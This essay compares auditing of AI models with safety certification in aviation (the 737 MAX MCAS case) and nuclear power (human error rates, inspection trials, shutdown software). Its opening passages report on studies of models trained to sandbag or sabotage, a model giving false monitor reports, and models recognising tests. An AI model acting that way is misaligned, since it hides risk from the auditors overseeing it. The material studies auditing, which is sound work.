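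Unlike auditors in a real audit, the agents in this test were given a possible cause to judge and didn't have to think of one. Anyone with access to the model could make the proposed change and see what happened, which would be more reliable than any of the tools. The tools would be most valuable for faults that auditors can't investigate this way, but those are also the faults for which it is hardest to check whether a tool is right. Since the tests used AI agents, they don't directly show how much the tools help people.

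### What carries over to real audits

The way researchers plant a fault may make it easier to find than a natural one. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food or mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

How easily tools could detect a quirk still varied greatly. Detection was often harder when the researchers had built the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards. Natural faults presumably arise during ordinary training too, so games that add the fault afterwards probably overestimate how well these tools would work in a real audit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found a correlation between measures of how realistic such models are and how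 auditable they are, but it didn't show that one causes the other.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident. The second model might, for instance, work out its strategy in written reasoning that an auditor can read.

Auditors in a game also know that there is probably something to find. If serious hidden faults are rare in real models, false alarms become a much bigger problem. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models, 20 of which are faulty. If they catch 90% of the faulty models and wrongly flag 20% of the others, they will flag 18 faulty models and 196 sound ones, so only about 8% of their warnings will be right. Auditors may also search less thoroughly when faults are rare, as Wolfe's volunteers did when targets were rare.

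A game also has a correct answer, while real auditors may disagree about what counts as a fault. Even in the sabotage game, Bowman found that one of the innocent models had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and he had to decide whether this was sabotage or ordinary bad behaviour.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science blog that this could lead auditors to systematically underestimate the risk. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Noqta reports that they found such signs in about 16% of test tasks involving destructive code and 26% of coding benchmark questions. Anthropic puts the figure below 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share.

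These figures come from a tool that sometimes produces false descriptions, and nobody can directly check whether the model suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find fewer signs of suspicion when they made the tests more realistic, which suggests that the tool measures something real. But a model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four leading models could tell tests from real use and whether they would sabotage safety research. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave an auditing agent real instructions, tools and code to build its tests from. This made the tests more realistic but didn't significantly change how often models cheated on their tasks, so the less realistic tests don't seem to have been badly misleading, at least about cheating.

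## What accident investigations show about aviation certification

Accident investigators start from a fault that has already done harm and work back to the people who could have caught it, whereas researchers running an auditing game plant the fault themselves. The Boeing 737 MAX is a particularly useful case from aviation. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months of each other after the FAA had certified the model. The FAA then asked a panel of 29 people, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how this had happened. A former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates American air accidents, led the panel. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and those from the FAA had played no part in certifying the aircraft. The panel published its findings as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

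### How regulators approve aircraft software

Before programmers write flight software, safety engineers work out what could happen if each function failed, or acted when it shouldn't. They classify each failure by its worst effect, from "catastrophic", which usually means losing the aircraft, down to no effect on safety. Nobody can test software long enough to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures. The class therefore sets a software level, which determines how much checking the developers must do and document.

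A standard called DO-178C, which dates from 2011, lists the objectives for each level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts the standard as a way to comply with the rules, and asks developers who use it to satisfy every objective for their level. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, counts the objectives as follows:

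| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Other counts put the last column three lower at levels A to D.

Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents. Engineers start with requirements for the whole system, turn these into high-level requirements for the software, and turn those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler turns it into the code that runs on the aircraft. At each step somebody checks that the result complies with the one before. Developers also keep traceability records that link requirements, code and tests.

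According to *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), independent checkers of level B software must confirm, among other things, that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, the algorithms are accurate, and the source code complies with the low-level requirements. They must also confirm that the tests have run every statement in the program and produced both outcomes of every decision.

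Level A adds a stricter testing requirement. Suppose a warning should sound when an aircraft is close to the ground and its wheels are up. Testers have to show that each of the two conditions can change the result by itself. This takes at least three tests. The warning should sound when the aircraft is low with its wheels up, but not when it is low with its wheels down or high with its wheels up.

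LDRA, another company that sells testing tools, summarises the standard's official commentary on what "independent" means in *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*. The checker must be someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, but can work for the same company and report to the same manager. The rule is meant to stop someone who misreads a requirement from writing both faulty code and a test that repeats the mistake. Someone other than the programmer must therefore write the tests based on low-level requirements, though the programmer may write those based on high-level ones.

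This rule should catch many individual slips, but it guarantees neither organisational nor statistical independence.

It is also unclear how much each objective contributes to safety. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on why they were necessary, and less still on why an objective should apply at one level and not another.

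At Boeing, employees called engineering unit members decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the rules. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, most of the world's aviation authorities delegate work this way, which gives them access to expertise they don't have themselves.

### What MCAS did

Boeing based the MAX on earlier versions of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX had new engines and a different aerodynamic shape, and without some correction it might not have met the FAA's handling rules in tight turns at high speed. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail.

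MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was too high. The aircraft had two sensors measuring this angle, but MCAS relied on only one. A fact sheet from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes this as contrary to long-standing engineering principles and to an FAA requirement.

If the sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down. The pilots could use switches on the control column to move the stabiliser back, but MCAS would then reset and push the nose down again. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft before allowing it to fly again, the first two safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated nose-down commands.

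On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with unwanted movement of the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, and three days later the FAA grounded all MAX aircraft. The two crashes killed 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

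### A function that outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. During flight testing, it found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions.

The control surfaces at the tail have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in each activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In high-speed turns, MCAS had activated only if there was a high g-force as well as a high angle of attack. An aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without a high g-force, so the extended version relied only on the angle-of-attack sensor. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review said MCAS had changed from a "relatively benign system" to a much more aggressive one.

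Safety engineers should revisit their hazard analysis after a change like this. The panel found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard analysis and safety assessment. Some of the certification documents, including the preliminary safety assessment, never described the extension to low speeds. A careful reviewer could have read those documents, found no mistake in them and approved a design that Boeing had already changed. Experiments on code review don't measure this kind of failure, because their participants always have the current version of the code.

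The rules for modified aircraft made the change harder to notice. A manufacturer has to reassess the parts of a design it changes and the areas those changes affect, but not the rest. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address how changes add up or interact. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread across several of them.

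### Assumptions about pilots

The danger of an MCAS failure depended on how quickly pilots responded. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. According to the panel, manufacturers seem to have turned this guidance into a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over 1 degree, which Boeing assumed pilots could handle. It would move the full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

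The panel found no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second figure dates to at least 1968, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. In FAA studies of private pilots, some took many minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

Test pilots know which malfunction is coming and how to respond. An airline pilot on a routine flight is more like the volunteers who had to notice when reliable automation failed while they were busy with other tasks.

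Boeing had evidence that its assumption could be wrong, but didn't share that evidence with the FAA. Congressional investigators found that in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic.

The NTSB also found that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser moving when it shouldn't, but not the sensor failure that could cause this. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off other warnings. The crews therefore had to find the important problem among several. In September 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for how multiple warnings affect pilots. Insurance Journal (2019) summarised its recommendations as a call for better flight testing of such systems.

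Boeing also made an assumption that made a safety target easier to meet. It classed one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, so the probability could be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing then multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, a figure for how likely the aircraft was to be in a certain part of its flight range. This allowed the failure itself to have a probability of up to one in 10,000. The panel objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests, and that using it to meet a safety target was not standard practice.

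### Who saw which version

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But different people had different parts of the information:

| Group | What they had |
|---|---|
| Boeing's safety engineers | The detailed hazard analysis and its assumptions, in internal documents |
| FAA certification engineers | A summary of that analysis, and descriptions of MCAS scattered across documents that were partly out of date |
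| FAA staff who assessed pilot training | A draft operating manual from which Boeing had removed the information on MCAS |

The summary reached the FAA only when the aircraft was about to begin certification flight tests, which the panel considered much too late for the FAA to influence the design. Some FAA staff attended briefings on MCAS, but the panel couldn't see what Boeing had told them. It concluded that the certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

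The FAA at first kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing. It delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans at the start, and more as the work went on.

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. They had to audit Boeing's delegated work and review the work the FAA had kept. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them were new to the job.

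The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. If one of them had a problem with a design, they had to try to resolve it inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand how it wanted them to show compliance, and had to submit a summary of the conversation afterwards.

The panel wrote that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. It believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, so well-informed FAA engineers would probably have asked for a separate technical paper on it. The panel thought such a paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots move with the control column.

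This is plausible, but the panel members knew which system had failed before they opened the files. The FAA's engineers would have had to pick that system out of a very large number of documents while also overseeing Boeing's other programmes.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was harsher. It accused Boeing of concealing crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and said Boeing employees were working under visible schedule pressure, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. The international panel's findings don't establish what Boeing intended, but they support the claim that the FAA lacked the information it needed.

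### What Congress changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, and to keep that information up to date. The FAA can't delegate its findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA also approves each employee who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer, and the law forbids the manufacturer to interfere with those employees' work.

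These measures address many of the failures in the MAX's certification, but it is harder to tell how well they work. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members.

The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. It renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf for three years from June 2025. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that each new 737 MAX and 787 needs before delivery. The FAA had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly, whereas the MCAS failure concerned the approval of the design.

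### Correct code for the wrong requirement

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that modern aircraft fail because of wrong requirements, not wrong code, and they call the MCAS crashes a typical but egregious example. MCAS appears to have done what Boeing specified. If the requirement was to move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second whenever the sensor reported too high an angle, an independent checker could trace it to the code, run every test and correctly report that the code complied. That work would not lead the checker to ask what would happen if the sensor was wrong.

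Holloway and Graydon explain that DO-178C can't prevent this because it assumes that a separate safety process has produced sound requirements and assigned the right software level. Developers who follow the standard may correctly implement bad requirements. If safety engineers set the level too low, developers will do fewer checks and are more likely to miss a critical fault. Holloway and Graydon also doubt that safety assessment and software development can remain separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

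The good record of certified flight software therefore doesn't show that reviewers judge requirements as well as they check code. It also doesn't show what share of faults code reviewers catch, because other safeguards can keep a missed fault from causing an accident.

In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suddenly pitched up after leaving Perth. A software error had allowed one of the plane's computers to use data from a sensor it had already recorded as faulty. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and returned safely. Certification hadn't revealed the error, but the flight doesn't count as an accident caused by faulty code because nobody was hurt.

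### What else keeps aircraft safe

The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Software review explains only part of this safety record.

Redundancy is another reason for it. Engineers try to ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, usually by adding a second sensor, computer or control that can take over. MCAS was dangerous largely because Boeing departed from this principle. If MCAS had compared the two sensors and shut itself off when they disagreed, one faulty sensor couldn't have triggered it. This protection would have worked even if no reviewer had considered that a sensor might fail.

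Trained pilots provide further protection, although the four-second assumption shows that designers can easily expect too much of them. The same faulty sensor had activated MCAS on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. That crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and reached their destination, but the next day's crew left the power on and the aircraft crashed.

Airlines and manufacturers also report incidents, so regulators can order changes across a whole fleet after a single event. This works only if somebody interprets the event correctly and acts in time. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and relied on the new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened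 three months after the analysis.

Finally, manufacturers change their designs gradually, so most of a new aircraft's design has already been proven in service. But an old component can be unsafe in a new aircraft. Boeing had used an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker based on the 767, and the panel noted important differences between the two versions. It criticised Boeing for reusing data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough whether they still applied.

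A more recent case shows several of these protections working. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. The crew diverted to Tampa, and some passengers went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. On 28 November it told airlines to modify about 6,000 aircraft, and EASA made the work compulsory before each aircraft's next normal flight. On most of the aircraft, engineers only had to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification.

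Returning to the earlier version solved the problem, so the newer one had presumably introduced a weakness or removed a protection. The newer version had still passed certification, and the problem appeared in flight. Airbus didn't say in its announcement whether the mistake was in the requirements or in the code, so the case neither supports nor contradicts Bloomfield and Rushby's claim. The case does show how aviation can recover when a reviewer misses a problem. The pilots landed the aircraft, the airline and Airbus investigated, and engineers could return to a proven version.

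The recall also shows how fast one software update spread the same weakness to thousands of aircraft. A second computer running the same software might not have protected them.

### Machine learning

Regulators are now deciding how much of the aviation certification system they can apply to machine learning. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for detailed rules on AI in aviation and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that learns from data and either assists people or works in a team with them, but not AI that acts without human oversight.

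EASA's proposal would replace part of the usual comparison between code and requirements with checks on how developers trained the system. Developers would have to define the system's operating conditions, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the finished model on data not used in training. EASA planned to follow this general proposal with rules for particular areas of aviation.

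The FAA has published a roadmap for AI, which sets out its plans but doesn't bind manufacturers. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) report in *Catastrophic Liability* that the roadmap treats AI as a tool and calls for a clear division between human and automated responsibilities. They doubt that the European and American roadmaps do enough about people relying too heavily on AI. The FAA's roadmap also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. An assessor can test the first kind once and know that the aircraft will carry the same model, but a system that keeps learning may soon differ from the one the assessor approved.

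SAE International and EUROCAE designed their draft standard for models that have finished training. It would serve roughly the same purpose for those models as DO-178C does for ordinary software.

None of these proposals removes the need for the hazard analysis that failed on the MAX, and machine learning may make that analysis harder. For example, engineers can require a landing aid to recognise runways in light fog, but the training pictures largely determine what it classifies as a runway. A reviewer can check how the developers chose those pictures, but somebody still has to work out what happens if the aid reports a runway that isn't there and the pilot takes ten seconds to notice.

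## Nuclear power's error data and inspection record

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study to support the assumption that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. Nuclear engineers have to make similar assumptions about people, and since the 1970s they have expressed them as probabilities. To estimate the chance of a serious accident, they trace the combinations of failures that could lead to one. Some of these failures are human, such as leaving a valve shut after maintenance, so engineers need figures for how often people make such mistakes and how often someone else notices them.

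### How often a checker misses someone else's mistake

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes the best-known method for estimating human error probabilities, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann wrote the handbook for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and published the final version in 1983. An analyst using THERP divides a job into steps, gives each step a probability of error, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and allows for the chance that somebody catches the error in time.

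For example, Swain and Guttmann estimated in their 1980 draft that an operator closing one of several similar valves side by side would choose the wrong one 5 times in 1,000. They assumed a checker would ordinarily be ten times as likely to miss this mistake as the operator was to make it, so the checker would miss 5% of such mistakes. On these estimates, a wrong choice would go undetected about once in 4,000 operations.

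The 1983 version gives these miss rates for different kinds of check:

| Kind of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a written list or procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without one | 20% |
| One-off check by someone who has a reason to be alert | 5% |
| Check that takes active work, such as a measurement | 1% |
| Second check of a routine task | 50% |
| Check of equipment on which the checker's own safety depends | 0.1% |

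Swain and Guttmann thought most of these figures could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. They gave no credit for a third checker.

These figures, including the 10% miss rate, don't apply to code review, because Swain and Guttmann assumed that the checker could see directly whether something was wrong, with "no interpretation" required. A checker can see whether a valve is open or shut, and the list shows which it should be. Someone reading a program has to work out what it does before they can judge whether that is right, and in the code review experiments people often missed half of the faults or more.

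Swain and Guttmann thought people would often see what they expected to see, even in such simple work. Operators normally hang a tag on a valve when they shut it for maintenance. If the valve isn't completely shut, they estimated in the draft that the next person has a 50% chance of missing the problem, because that person will probably check only for the tag. If a supervisor tells an operator to reopen a valve and the operator forgets, there is a 90% chance that the supervisor won't find out, because operators so rarely forget a direct instruction that supervisors seldom check.

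Swain and Guttmann's draft also includes assumptions about how plants organise checking. They halved the miss rate when an operator checked a maintenance worker's work instead of another operator's, because they expected the operator to take more care. They gave no credit for checks that consisted of counting returned tags or reading the paperwork. They also estimated that operators using a checklist would misuse it half the time, for instance by doing several steps before ticking them all off together. Some reviewers with experience of nuclear plants or flight crews thought this estimate was much too low.

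Most of these numbers are informed guesses. Swain and Guttmann took the factor of ten from 1960s research on industrial inspection, and said they had "no objective data" on checkers in nuclear plants. They described some other estimates as useful approximations that weren't based on actual data. They considered the figures good enough to compare one procedure or layout with another, and to make rough comparisons between plants.

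### When the second checker misses the same thing

Swain and Guttmann also had to decide how much one person's miss should raise the chance that the next person misses the same thing. They defined five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, and gave each a formula. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), includes the same formulas in the worksheets for SPAR-H, a simpler method. In the table below, N is the second checker's miss rate when nothing links the two checks. The last two columns show the results when each checker misses 10% of errors working alone.

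| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | With N = 0.1 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The formulas are easier to understand if we imagine that the second checker sometimes copies the first. With high dependence, the second checker copies half the time and works independently the other half, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × N. The second checker copies one time in seven with moderate dependence and one time in 20 with low dependence.

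Making the second checker more careful therefore helps only up to a point. If N falls almost to zero, the chance of a second miss is still 5% with low dependence, 14% with moderate dependence and 50% with high dependence. To reduce it further, an organisation has to make the checks less alike.

Swain and Guttmann chose these levels of dependence by judgment, and an analyst must also use judgment to decide which one applies. SPAR-H makes that decision more systematic by basing it on whether the crew is the same, whether the two tasks are close together in time, whether they are in the same place, and whether the second person has any additional cues. The same crew working in the same place at about the same time gets complete dependence, so the second check adds nothing. Even a different crew working at a different time gets low dependence.

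The SPAR-H worksheets also require at least moderate dependence for the third error in a series and at least high dependence for the fourth. Suppose four people check something in turn, and each would miss 10% of the faults if working alone. If their misses were independent, one fault in 10,000 would get past all four. With low dependence for the second person, moderate for the third and high for the fourth, about one in 550 would.

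In Eckhardt and Lee's model, people miss the same faults because those faults are hard to find, while these formulas are mainly about how people work together. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) describes what can go wrong when a verifier watches an operator work. The verifier sees the operator read the procedure, check the label and turn the valve, and naturally assumes that all of it was right, but the operator may have misread the label. The department therefore recommends that the verifier come later, after the operator has left, and go through the procedure from the beginning.

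Hospital data suggest that people rarely check each other's work independently, even when required to. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) describes a study by Westbrook and colleagues of nurses who had to double-check certain medicines. The nurses did a second check more than 90% of the time, but only 1% of administrations had a truly independent one. Mandatory double-checking had no significant association with medication errors. Giving medicine isn't the same as running a reactor, but an auditor who looked only at the nurses' signatures would have wrongly concluded that the checks were independent and were reducing errors.

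### Comparing the predictions with real crews

For many years, researchers mostly tested methods such as THERP by comparing them with one another, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. In the study it describes, fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents in a control room at Halden, Norway. Without knowing the results, teams of analysts predicted how the crews would perform, and a separate group of experts compared the predictions with what the crews actually did.

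The NRC describes nine of the actions the teams had to predict, all following a burst steam generator tube. Its documentation of a later phase covers four more actions, which followed the loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) brings together the lessons for the different methods.

*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the predicted and observed results spread over nearly three orders of magnitude. Some predictions underestimated the crews' error rate in one scenario and overestimated it in another. The methods lacked clear guidance, so the depth of a team's analysis depended largely on the analysts' knowledge and experience. In a later American study, several teams applying the same method to the same scenarios also got different results.

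Fourteen crews are also too few to test the smaller probabilities. If none of them fails at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Predictions of 10% and one in 1,000 would both be consistent with that result. The simulator runs are much better at showing which tasks crews find hard and why.

These studies were about crews diagnosing and controlling accidents, so they provide little evidence about THERP's figures for people who check valves and tags. The 10% miss rate and the dependence formulas remain largely untested assumptions, although they are more realistic than assuming independence. The NRC has since developed another method, IDHEAS-G, and searched widely in the research literature for human error data to support it.

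### Blind tests for crack inspectors

Nuclear power has much better evidence on how well inspectors find cracks in steel. Inspectors usually send ultrasound into a weld and interpret the echoes. Researchers can make test blocks with known flaws, give them to inspectors who don't know where the flaws are, and count how many the inspectors find. This is the same idea as seeding faults in a program.

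The best-known trials belonged to an international series called PISC, which began in the 1970s. For the first, researchers put flaws into thick welded plates like those of a reactor vessel, and teams from several countries inspected them. The researchers then cut the plates open to determine the flaws' actual positions and sizes. Teams that followed the standard procedure of the time missed some large flaws that teams with more sensitive methods found. Later trials covered other components and kinds of flaw, and the results again differed widely between techniques and between teams.

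The NRC paid for a similar trial in which seven teams of working inspectors examined test pieces with two kinds of crack. The inspectors did best on ordinary steel with a protective lining, less well on wrought stainless steel and worst on cast stainless steel. Their estimates of crack depth had little relation to the true depth, which engineers use to decide whether a plant can keep running until the next inspection.

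Several such trials took place between 1981 and 1990. The NRC later had three of them reanalysed on a common basis so that researchers could tell whether new technology was improving detection. In another trial, inspectors examined 22 test blocks, 19 with simulated cracks and three without, and the NRC scored false alarms as well as detections. Eddy current testing, which uses a magnetic field to find breaks in the metal, was the best technique when inspectors could reach the cracked surface, but in practice they often can't.

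In 2012 the NRC agreed with organisations in five other countries to test newer techniques. They held both open and blind trials so that they could study experimental methods separately from how well inspectors performed with established ones.

Since a 1999 rule change, American regulators have also required inspectors who use ultrasound on important reactor components to qualify by finding flaws in test specimens. A qualified inspector may do worse on a hot, cramped night shift than in the test, so the test doesn't measure the detection rate in real inspections. But passing shows that the inspector and the technique can find flaws under good conditions. Regulators could give reviewers of safety-critical software a similar test, using deliberately planted faults.

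### The shutdown software at Darlington

In the late 1980s, Ontario Hydro was finishing a nuclear plant at Darlington, east of Toronto. Each reactor had two separate shutdown systems, one that dropped neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injected a neutron-absorbing liquid. Earlier Canadian plants had relied on conventional hardware to decide when to shut down. At Darlington, software made that decision in both systems, and the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, wasn't convinced the software was correct.

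The board brought in David Parnas, a software engineering researcher. He and his colleagues Asmis and Madey described the approach in *Assessment of Safety-Critical Software in Nuclear Power Plants* (1991). It relied on tables that set out what the software should do, and did, in every possible case. A simplified table for one shutdown signal might look like this:

| Reactor power | Shutdown signal |
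|---|---|
| Above the upper limit | On |
| Between the two limits | Same as before |
| Below the lower limit | Off |

A reader can check that the rows cover every possible power level and that no two overlap. In this example the rows don't overlap, but none of them covers a power level exactly equal to one of the limits. Someone reading an English description could easily miss this gap.

The inspection had four stages, with a different group of people for each:

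1. One group turned the written requirements into tables.
2. A second group worked through the code and wrote tables of what it actually did.
3. A third group compared the two sets and proved by hand that they matched, or recorded where they didn't.
4. A fourth group checked the work of the others.

The second group's job resembles the reading technique in Basili and Selby's experiment. Skimming is difficult because a reader has to understand a piece of code to fill in its table. The code readers also worked separately from those who tabulated the requirements, so they were less likely to misread the code as matching the requirements.

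The inspection held up the licence for a reactor that was otherwise almost ready, and each month of delay cost Ontario Hydro millions of dollars in interest. The board eventually allowed the plant to start but required the company to redesign the software, because the existing programs were so hard to understand that nobody could change them with confidence. Engineers on the redesign used similar tables from the beginning instead of reconstructing them from finished code.

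Darlington shows that people can read a real safety system far more thoroughly than in a typical code review. The share of faults they found is unknown, because nobody knew how many there were. The proofs compared the code with the requirements, so they couldn't reveal a danger missing from both, such as the failure that made MCAS deadly.

### Sizewell B and its simpler backup

Britain faced a similar problem with Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk that began generating electricity in 1995. Its primary protection system monitors the reactor and shuts it down if something goes wrong. The software had roughly 100,000 lines, far too many to check by hand with the methods used at Darlington.

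The British regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, required that the developers show they had built the software well and that people outside the development team examine the finished product. For this examination, analysts used a tool that translated the code into mathematical form and helped them compare it with the specification. Other engineers checked that the program stored in the computer's memory chips matched the source code the analysts had read, in case the compiler had introduced an error. A separate team ran the system through many simulated emergencies.

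Each of these checks could catch faults that the others would miss, which makes a second checker worth having. An analyst reading source code can't see an error introduced by the compiler, and a tester can try only some of the possible emergencies.

Even after all this work, nobody claimed that the software was extremely reliable. The original goal was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The safety case assumed only that the software would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. By the formula for failure-free tests, demonstrating this takes about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure, compared with 30,000 for the original goal.

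The plant could accept the weaker claim partly because it had a secondary protection system built from magnetic components, with no software that a programming error could disable. The secondary system covered the more frequent kinds of emergency, and the plant relied on the primary system alone for rarer ones. If an emergency happens once in 1,000 years and the primary system's software fails to respond once in 1,000 times, an emergency without a response happens about once in a million years.

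Where both systems apply, the backup reduces how reliable the software must be shown to be. If the backup fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, the two systems can't fail together more often than that, even if the software never works. This limit holds whether or not their failures are independent.

If engineers also believe that the software fails only once in 1,000 demands, and that the failures are independent, they can multiply the two rates to get one joint failure in 10 million. This calculation does depend on independence. Using different technology in the two systems makes independence more plausible, but the same engineers may have decided what counts as an emergency for both, or the same maintenance team may have miscalibrated the sensors of both.

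A simple backup is also easier to audit, since people can understand and test it more completely than 100,000 lines of code. British regulators later raised the issue again with the UK EPR, whose protection systems relied heavily on computers. Its designers agreed to add a backup that didn't use computers.

### What the inspectors saw at Davis-Besse

Careful software analysis is of little use if people overlook obvious damage elsewhere in the plant, an oversight that brought Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, close to a serious accident. The water in its reactor contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if the water leaks and dries out.

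In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole about the size of an American football beside the nozzle. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only the stainless-steel lining to hold back the hot, pressurised water. The lining was less than half an inch thick and was not designed to withstand that pressure on its own.

The damage had probably developed over several years, and there had been plenty of signs:

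- Staff had seen deposits of boric acid on the lid during several refuelling shutdowns. In 2000 the deposits were reddish brown, which suggested rust. Staff didn't remove them all, so nobody could inspect the steel underneath.
- Rust and boric acid had clogged the filters of the plant's air monitors. Staff who had once changed the filters about once a month had to do so every day or two.
- Boric acid had also built up on the air coolers around the reactor, which needed repeated cleaning.

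The Davis-Besse staff had an innocent explanation for the deposits, because flanges above the lid had leaked before. They treated each symptom as a maintenance problem and didn't establish that the lid was sound. Some participants in the experiment on silent coding faults also failed to recognise the evidence in front of them, but they had only minutes to consider it, not years.

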